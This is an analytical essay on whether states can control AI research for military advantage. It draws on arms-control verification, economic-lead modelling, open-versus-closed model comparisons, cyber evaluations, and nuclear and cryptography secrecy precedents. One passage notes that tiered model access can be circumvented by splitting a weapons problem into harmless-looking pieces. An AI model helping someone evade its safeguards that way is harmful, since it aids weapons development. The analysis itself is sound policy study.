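Military and civilian projects can still diverge after using the same AI model. An AI system could search for promising battery chemistries for both cars and unmanned submarines, but the two projects would then need different data, tests and factories. A car battery has to be cheap and survive thousands of charges, while a submarine battery can cost far more but has to work under pressure and make no noise.

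Some military data, such as records of nuclear tests and recordings of enemy submarines, are hard to replace. They are of little use to a car maker, but a company without them would struggle to design a warhead or a sonar system, however good its AI models were. Missile ranges and explosives laboratories are also specialised, and a rival can watch many of them from space. Secrecy laws keep military and civilian researchers from talking freely. Military and civilian research therefore overlap almost completely in models, chips and general methods, partly in laboratories and data, and only weakly in test ranges and production lines.

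Military and commercial buyers also differ. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI companies and then interviewed some of them about working for the US Department of Defense. They generally saw the department as an attractive customer, but its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles. AI companies preferred flexible agreements they could revise as work progressed, whereas traditional defence contracts fix the requirements in advance. Bowne recommends wider use of a more flexible kind of agreement that US law already allows. This separation between commercial AI and the military is real, but a government can remove it by changing its own rules, and in a crisis it probably would.

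A company can also divide access to a shared model into tiers. It might give the public a version that refuses to help with weapons and reserve the full version for vetted users. This can keep a powerful tool away from terrorists and some foreign governments. It works less well against a patient engineer who breaks a weapons problem into harmless-looking pieces, such as calculating how a metal plate behaves under heat.

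Tiers also do little to separate the military and economic advantages of the country that controls the model. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put a version of Claude on a top-secret network, where the National Nuclear Security Administration could use it to assess nuclear risks. The company could sell Claude to insurers at the same time. As with GPS, whoever controls the system can use both tiers and change the boundary between them.

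### Dividing military from civilian AI by agreement

If the technology does not provide a clear line between military and civilian AI, states could try to draw one. Vaynman and Volpe explain why this would be hard to do with an ordinary arms control treaty. Inspectors have to find violations without learning too many other secrets. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would need to examine models, training data and how people use them. But AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so the same inspection would expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

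Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. Civilian and military enrichment look alike, but they take place at a few isolated sites, so inspecting them reveals little about the country's tanks or its car industry. Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" because of this difference. Space technology is more like AI. In failed US-Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also disable it.

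However, states can sometimes make the military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the superpowers used similar launch pads for nuclear missiles and space rockets. They later moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground. Each side could then count the other's missiles by satellite, which made the treaties of the 1970s easier to verify.

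Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to do something similar deliberately, by forming a cartel. Its members would require military AI systems to carry cryptographic markers, run on separate hardware or networks, and give explanations that auditors can follow. Countries that wanted military AI or security guarantees from the members would have to adopt the same rules. A precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports to countries outside it.

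The plan works only if states don't gain by cheating. Vaynman and Volpe accept that it would fail if a state could keep a secret lead for long, if the lead brought a large advantage, or if the rules forced companies to reveal valuable secrets. They also expect breakthroughs to be fairly public, because private companies lead the field. That was only partly true in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in encryption but kept the methods secret.

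A more basic problem is that markers identify only military systems whose owners comply, so an unmarked system may still be military. Markers also identify AI inside weapons, whereas premise 3 is about AI that invents weapons. If a model designs a better rocket motor, the missile need not contain any AI. To cover research, the cartel would have to monitor the questions scientists ask their models, which would again raise the problem of exposing secrets.

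### China's military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to bring the military and civilian sectors together, which is different from what premise 3 means by fusion. Xi Jinping, China's leader, made the policy a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission to oversee it in 2017. The government wants private companies and universities to contribute to defence work (spin-on), military findings to reach civilian industry (spin-off), and both sides to share research capacity, including laboratories and equipment.

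A government can have such a policy for technologies that are easy to tell apart, for example by ordering a shipyard to build both ferries and frigates. Conversely, a country's AI research could be fused in the strict sense even if all its AI companies refused military contracts.

The policy is evidence that the two sectors are still separate and hard to join, since a state would not need a high-level commission to join sectors that were already inseparable. State-owned arms companies had long dominated China's defence market, and private firms needed licences and security clearances to enter it. Bowne found similar obstacles in the United States, and the Pentagon has its own programmes for overcoming them, including an office it opened in Silicon Valley in 2015.

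The policy does change how a rival should judge China's civilian research. In the thought experiment, B could not tell whether A would use its capacity for weapons. A government that openly plans to use civilian research for its armed forces has largely removed that doubt, and has given up some of the visible restraint that makes latent capability less alarming. But repealing the policy would reassure China's rivals only a little, because the models, chips and researchers would remain. China has the same reason to worry about American AI companies, however the US government describes its arrangements with them.

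## When a lead in research grows and when it fades

A state's research capacity gives it an advantage only while its rivals have less. Premise 4 is that such a lead lasts long enough to matter. Followers usually catch up by copying, hiring and investing, so a lead in AI research must either produce economic or military gains before then or widen faster than they can close it.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models the second possibility. He calls an economic advantage decisive when feedback within the economy keeps widening the lead until the follower can do nothing in time to restore the balance. This can happen even if the leader has no wonder weapon and does not want to dominate anyone.

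### Three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, T, is the difference in how much a given amount of work produces, whether people or AI systems do it. The deployment gap, D, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap, H, is the difference in chips, data centres and electricity. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 1.4 means four times as much.

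In simplified notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = s₁ + f × T + p × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

change in D = s₂ + u × T − d × D − b × (D − H, if positive)

change in H = s₃ + r × Y − w × H

Y is the income gap. If hardware is plentiful and investors respond quickly to higher productivity, Y = T + D.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| f | How a technology lead affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
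| p | How much AI improves through practical use | 0 to 1 |
| u | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| d | How fast a deployment lead fades | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| b | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| r | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| w | How fast a hardware lead fades | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| s₁, s₂, s₃ | The leader's temporary head starts | 0 to 1 |

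The most important of these is f. When f is negative, followers copy the leader's technology faster than the leader can build on it. If f were −0.14 and no other forces were at work, followers would halve the gap in about five years. When f is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI, and the gap grows whatever the other values are.

A lead can also grow when f is negative. Suppose that hardware is plentiful, and that leads in technology and deployment both fade by about 20 per cent a year. Better technology encourages wider use, which provides experience for improving the technology. The lead grows if this loop is stronger than the fading:

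p × u > |f| × d

The right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If p and u are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the lead fades. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" example, both are 0.9, so their product is 0.81 and the lead grows.

When hardware is scarce, the loop depends on income instead. Higher income pays for more chips, which allow wider use, and wider use improves the technology. If investment responds quickly, the lead grows when p × r > |f| × (w − r). For example, if a technology lead fades by 15 per cent a year (|f| = 0.15), a hardware lead fades by 20 per cent (w = 0.20) and r is 0.05, then p has to exceed 0.45. A chip shortage therefore slows the leader at first, but may later protect it from a follower that cannot afford as many chips.

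### How strongly AI research could feed on itself

Sytsma bases the upper limit for f on estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of how much automated research would speed up AI software. Recent software progress has been worth a doubling of computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms (0.69 ÷ 0.5). Eth and Davidson think automation could make this three to six times as fast. Sytsma chooses four, which adds three times the original speed. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

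f = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 a year

At that value, the logarithmic gap would double every 17 months. If the leader's technology started out twice as good as the follower's, it would be four times as good after 17 months and sixteen times as good after 34.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. If only a tenth remained, f would be about 0.2. The same is true if automation only doubled the pace of progress, which is roughly the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic.

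The calculation also measures something slightly different from f. It gives the rate at which the gap would grow between a leader with automated research and a follower without it, about 0.5 a year whatever the size of the gap. In the equation, f multiplies the existing gap, so a larger gap grows faster. The two rates are equal only when T is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The original estimate no longer applies once the follower has automated its own research.

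### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges. The head start lasted between three months and two years, and investment responded either quickly or slowly.

The lead faded in about 20 per cent of runs. In about half, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. If the two started equal, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to open that gap. Of the 2,024 runs that reached it, 96 per cent were explosive, meaning they had a positive f. Nearly all the others depended on the loop from income to hardware, and only two on the development flywheel alone. The explosive runs took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others took longer.

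With fast investment, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent but hardly changed how often the lead faded. This is because the feedback terms in the equations determine whether a gap eventually grows, while the head start determines its initial size.

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented.

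| Policy | Explosive runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the explosive outcomes if the follower acted early enough. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, and that a government should find out which feedback is driving a lead before choosing a response.

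The figure for explosive runs is low partly because the policy has little effect in the model. Strong denial lowers f by only 0.06, while f can be as high as 0.5, so denial rarely turns the feedback negative. The 92.8 per cent is also less reliable than it looks because it comes from only about 80 runs. Since the follower denies chips to the leader, neither figure shows how well American chip controls would preserve an American lead over China.

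### What the results depend on

The shares say more about Sytsma's ranges than about the likely future. He intended them to explore possibilities, not to forecast. Five eighths of the range for f is positive, so about five eighths of the runs began with self-reinforcing AI progress. His counts imply that about 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Someone who considers self-reinforcing progress less likely can reweight the results:

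| Chance that f is positive | Lead fades | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 5% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 50% | 28% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 21% | 51% |

The table keeps Sytsma's other ranges, which are also uncertain. He had no evidence for p and u and allowed each to take any value from 0 to 1. If leads fade by 20 per cent a year and hardware is plentiful, the gap grows for about five out of six random pairs of p and u.

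Many of the "divergent" leads are also small. In 28 per cent of runs, the gap would eventually become enormous under the equations but stayed below a hundredfold throughout the 20 years. On average, the leader in these runs ended up only 1.3 times as rich as the follower, which is an ordinary difference between rich countries.

Sytsma holds the values constant as the gap grows, although a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a large but finite size. He also leaves out trade in goods and services, so the follower cannot grow richer by buying the leader's AI.

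Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in all work. An appendix relaxes this assumption, and a decisive advantage is still possible because a lead in AI labour matters more as AI does more of the work. This holds if AI can replace people fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1). If the elasticity is below 1, people become a bottleneck, like the experiments in the battery laboratory.

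### From income to force

The model has no military sector, and Sytsma says that calling an economic advantage decisive does not imply that the leader could coerce its rival. How much an economic lead adds to military power depends greatly on the size of the lead. A leader a hundred times as rich as its rival could spend as much on arms as the rival's entire output by using 1 per cent of its own. If the leader were 1.3 times as rich and spent 3 per cent of its output on arms, the rival could match that spending with 3.9 per cent of its own output.

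A very large income gap would make military dominance easier to afford but would not guarantee it. Even an enormous military budget takes years to turn into ships and trained crews. The follower would also see the gap widening, and in the average explosive run it would have about ten years to build more nuclear weapons or threaten the leader's data centres. Fearon's example of North Korea suggests that a small economy can deter a far richer one.

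In codebreaking and cyber operations, the technology gap matters more than the income gap, so a state could gain an advantage from a research lead too short to affect its income. The size and duration of current leads therefore matter even if Sytsma's loops never start.

### How far behind the followers are

The best AI models are American and closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. The gap between them is a rough measure of the American lead.

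*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major open model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

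The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking. Its tests included 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was at the longer end of that range for the network attack, which requires carrying out a long plan.

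| Models compared with the best closed ones | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open models, general ability, October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open model, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
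| Open models, hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The lag in general ability has changed little and the lag in hacking has shortened, which is not what one would expect if the leader were rapidly pulling away. But if progress accelerates, the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Progress has accelerated on Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of how efficiently models choose experiments. At the pace before December 2025, a model four months ahead would have been 1.2 times as efficient as its follower, compared with 2.5 times at the pace since then. In Sytsma's terms, T has risen from 0.2 to 0.9 for the same four-month lag.

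Something like this may have happened in hacking. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will match them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, partly on turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. On Raschka's general index, K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. A follower can therefore be close in general ability and much further behind in a skill with direct military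 uses.

A country's lead can also outlast any one company's. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. But American companies have mostly lost the lead to each other, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, including the ones behind the mathematical results of October 2026. A government with access to such models may be further ahead than they show, unless its rivals have unreleased models that are just as good.

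### How a lead leaks

Selling access to a model helps rivals copy it through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of building a system to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Fedasiuk thinks nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thinks ending distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, since they do serious research of their own. He credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1, an open Chinese model from January 2025, mainly to a change in training methods, not to copying.

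In Sytsma's development flywheel, the leader improves its AI by having many people use it, but those users include people who work for its rivals. A leader that learns more from use (a higher p) may therefore also be copied faster (a lower f). Sytsma draws the two values independently, so his simulations include many leaders that learn a lot from their customers and reveal little to their rivals. A leader could keep its best model secret, but it would then lose the revenue from that model and much of the learning that comes from customers using it.

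The leader in research may not lead in deployment. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. According to Fedasiuk, many American software developers now rely on Chinese models. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that American companies should "absolutely" use them where they offer better value. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper Chinese models.

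In Sytsma's simulations, the same bloc always holds any starting advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. Open models can split these advantages between blocs. An American firm that runs a Chinese model on American chips adds to American output and may pay the Chinese developer nothing, but it also takes business from the American developers whose revenue funds frontier research. China can deploy its own models widely even if they aren't the best, but it still needs the chips to run them.

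There seems to be no direct comparison of how fast published and unpublished findings spread, but AI models allow a rough one. A rival can download published weights on the day they appear. Matching a closed model has usually taken between two and seven months in recent comparisons, so keeping the weights secret delays rivals, but they can still reach the same result another way. R1, for example, matched a closed model's score after 130 days. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in internet cryptography independently, so neither could have kept the discovery to itself by staying silent.

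Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how the state uses it. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to repair their systems before attackers get similarly capable models without safeguards. Four months may be enough to fix or exploit many software flaws. In missile research, a four-month lead would make little difference unless it kept growing, because testing and production take years.

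## Earlier attempts by states to control research

Chinese developers have recently matched the best public American AI models within months of their release, so a US government that wanted a longer lead would have to slow them down. Premise 5 is that a state can do this. Governments have long restricted the sale of finished weapons but have less often tried to restrict knowledge or the means of producing it. The United States tried this with nuclear physics after the Second World War and, less completely, with patents and cryptography.

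### Nuclear research

Scientists were the first to keep nuclear research secret. In early 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold results that might help someone build a bomb. By June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers on fission before journals published them. One withheld result, described in Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists also tested graphite, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and chose heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

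The secrecy also alerted the Soviet Union. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded their work was now secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic research open and restricted only related technical information. Congress could not find a workable line between the two, so it created a category called Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such information is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment somebody produces it until the government releases it, even if that person has never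 worked for the government. The act also gave a new Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly on fissionable material, so the state controlled both the knowledge and the main physical input, which is close to what full control of AI research would require.

Secrecy slowed American research. Scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project could learn only what their own jobs required. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told the Senate in 1945 that without this rule the United States would most likely have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe. That is a guess by a critic of the rule, but Quist agrees that it caused a significant delay in at least one case.

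The law also kept most companies out of nuclear power. Under pressure from industry, Congress passed a new act in 1954 that let companies see some Restricted Data if they followed the Commission's security rules. The act also made declassification easier, and the United States began helping friendly countries build reactors. Quist writes that the government released too much and that some of the information helped other countries more than expected in working towards nuclear weapons. After India's 1974 nuclear test added to these concerns, Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some information that was no longer secret.

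Companies that did their own research were harder for the US Atomic Energy Commission to control. In 1960, several wanted to develop gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. A ban would have put American firms at a disadvantage, because European firms had done much of the recent work, but allowing the work was risky because a centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide. The Commission first let companies work under permits. Later in the decade it asked four of them to stop, and they did.

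The Atomic Energy Commission spent about five years drafting a regulation to cover secrets that private researchers produced. A Justice Department lawyer initially doubted that Congress had given the Commission this power, and the New York City Bar Association argued that the regulation would violate freedom of speech. The Commission shelved the regulation in 1969 and went back to negotiating contracts with individual companies.

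In 1979, the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts that Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data. To win an injunction, the defence secretary swore that Morland's description was correct in general, which confirmed the information the government wanted to suppress. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed essentially the same information.

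Despite its secrecy, the United States lost its monopoly in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The Senate committee that drafted the 1946 act had expected this, writing that other nations "can and will discover" the science. Yet few countries have built nuclear weapons since. The United States restricted both information and material, so one cannot tell from its record exactly how much each restriction contributed. Morland's case suggests that restricting material mattered more, because he could work out a design from public sources but could not have made the plutonium.

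### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to every field of technology. If the head of a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it.

In the 2025 fiscal year, 6,543 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, up from 5,915 in 2020. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the Navy requested almost half of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

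Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped pay for (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). *Your patent sucks* reports only 18 orders on private inventors in 2025. The patent office's director told Congress that it received about 475,000 applications that year (Squires, 2026), so the government issued about one such order for every 26,000 applications. The Invention Secrecy Act therefore mainly helps the government keep its own inventions secret.

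A secrecy order can be costly for the few companies it affects. In 1963 the government imposed one on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for a military aircraft. The company thought the tiles would be ideal for some commercial antenna work. The Air Force declassified them in 1970, but the order stayed in force until 1975. The law entitles inventors to compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations found this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and the department had rejected ten.

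The act also has a large gap because it applies only to people who seek a patent. A scientist can publish a method in a journal instead, and a company can keep it as a trade secret. If an AI company never applies to patent its training methods, the government has no application to block.

### The dispute over cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all advanced cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which introduced public-key cryptography, a way for people who have never met to communicate secretly over an open line. It is now the basis of most everyday internet security, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*. British government cryptographers had found the same idea a few years earlier and kept it secret, but academics still discovered it independently.

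The NSA feared that foreign governments would use such research to improve their codes, or that academics would rediscover methods it used in American ones. It had little legal authority over them, but it had several ways to apply pressure:

- In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the organisers of a conference that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms-export law. The conference went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, said that Meyer had acted on his own.
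- The same year, NSA officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive for research.
- In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a cheap voice scrambler by a group of Seattle inventors. It withdrew both within months, after protests.
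- In 1980 the NSA offered to take over the funding of Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA. He objected that it might classify his work and cut off his money if he refused to cooperate.

Inman wanted legal powers like those the Atomic Energy Commission had held. He did not get them, and the NSA settled for a voluntary system. The NSA invited authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal, but authors could ignore its advice. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the system handled about 46 papers. The NSA objected to two, and the two sides reached an agreement in both cases.

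Wallerstein attributes this partly to the field's small size. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject well and found few papers worrying, but it still feared that a "blockbuster" discovery might slip through.

The same system would struggle with automated research. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in a single day, and the cryptographers of 1982 would have needed more than seven years to produce that many. Reviewers could use AI to read them, but a government would still need experts to recognise the one result that mattered.

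Export law gave the government stronger control, because it treated encryption as a munition. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the rules also covered technical data, and officials applied them even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, where foreigners might be listening. In the early 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence before he could publish encryption software online. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court held that the constitutional protection of free speech covers computer code. An appeals court reached the same conclusion in a separate case in 2000.

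By the 1990s, software companies also had strong reasons to oppose the export controls on encryption. The standard American version of the Netscape web browser used 128-bit keys, while the export version used 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so the standard version had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible keys. American companies had to sell weaker products abroad than their foreign competitors could offer. Banks and online shops also needed encryption that criminals could not break.

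The government greatly relaxed the rules around 2000. Commercial demand was probably the main reason, since the controls had survived while few civilians used encryption. The court cases added pressure. The NSA also supported looser rules in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), which describes the agency's growing work to protect civilian communications. Inman later thought he should have worried less about the academic research, according to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015).

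### Open research as a policy

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to improve its weapons. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. The Corson report of 1982 found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open publication.

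In September 1985, President Reagan adopted the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (National Security Decision Directive 189). Under this policy, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A government agency that wants to control such work has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding funding. The policy rests on the view that American science is strong partly because researchers exchange ideas freely, so restrictions could harm the country more than leaks.

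Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that it left a loophole for further controls. The directive does allow restrictions under existing statutes. It also covers only federally funded work at universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes research that companies keep to themselves. It therefore does little to protect the private companies that lead AI research from state control.

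### The conditions for control

Research was easier for states to control when few organisations could do it, when it needed a scarce physical input, when civilians had little use for the results, and when the state started with a monopoly.

| Condition | Nuclear research, 1946 | Cryptography, 1977 | Cryptography, late 1990s | AI research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | Only at the frontier |
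| Scarce physical input | Yes, fissionable material | No | No | Partly, advanced chips |
| Small civilian demand | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Early state monopoly | Yes | Yes, but already ending | No | No |

AI research meets the first two conditions only in part. A handful of companies build the best models, but Chinese developers are close behind. Training requires chips, a physical input that governments can restrict, as they do through today's export rules. But stolen or published weights can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train them. Chips also have many more civilian uses than enriched uranium.

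Cryptography is the closest precedent for AI because its products are also software that people can copy at almost no cost and that companies throughout the economy want. Civilian demand for AI is already large, so strict controls would meet strong opposition from the start. However, encryption programs could run on any personal computer, while AI research depends on specialized chips. A state that controls the supply of those chips has more power over AI research than the NSA ever had over academic cryptography.

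Nuclear research is the best evidence that a state can control a whole field, but Congress gave the government its monopoly before there was a nuclear industry to object. The monopoly on information ended in 1954, after companies began to want reactors. A government that wanted similar control over AI would have to take it from companies that already have customers and investors.

The centrifuge case is a more promising precedent for partial control. The Commission opened reactor technology to industry while persuading four companies to give up centrifuge research that could have made bombs easier to build. The companies gave up little, because their efforts were modest and the Commission's own contractors were well ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise withheld their methods when they reported weaknesses in internet encryption. A government could probably get companies to guard a few such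 findings more easily than it could get them to restrict the models that produced them.

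## Which parts of AI research a state can control, and what governments have done

Advanced chips are the only part of AI research capacity that customs officers can stop at a border. The rest is files, online services, ideas and people. The table lists six parts and the American rules for each, because the leading developers are American.

| Part | How a state can control it | How it leaks | US rules in December 2026 |
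|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences, customs checks | Smuggling, rental | Licences for China and some other countries; limits on rental since November |
| Model weights | Secure storage, export licences | Theft, publication | A 2025 licensing rule that the government does not enforce |
| Access to running models | Licences, checks on customers | False accounts, distillation | No general licence; voluntary review before release |
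| Training data | Export licences | Sales abroad, copied model answers | General export law, so far unused |
| Methods | Trade secrecy, classification | Publication, departing staff, independent discovery | General export law, which exempts published work |
| People | Visas, travel limits, limits on what foreign staff may see | Job changes, emigration | Licences for showing controlled technology to foreign staff |

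### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It later extended the restrictions to other countries through which the chips might reach China (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, but both rely on factories in Taiwan and on foreign lithography machines, which print the circuits. American chip controls therefore work only as long as a few other governments cooperate.

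For years, Chinese companies that export controls stopped from buying chips could still rent them in another country's data centres and train models there, because no hardware crossed a border. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to discourage this. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said that China should not be able to dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would have allowed cloud companies to report suspicious customers but would not have required it.

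The Commerce Department went further on 16 November with an interim rule that limits remote access from certain countries to advanced chips and servers. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked the rule to an alleged espionage scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to that scandal. The rule is three weeks old, so nobody knows yet how well it works. That will depend largely on whether cloud companies can identify their customers, because a Chinese laboratory can rent chips through a company registered in another country.

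### How much chip controls still reach

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that seem to weaken the case for controlling chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more than compute to recent progress.

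An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If it runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 32,000 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in three months. A cluster of that size is large, but much smaller than the biggest ones.

Several laws use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses it to define frontier models. The Taiwanese newspaper report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) points out that some very capable models may therefore escape the law. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. To reach that level, a developer would need only about 3,200 of the same chips for three months, few enough for a smuggler to supply.

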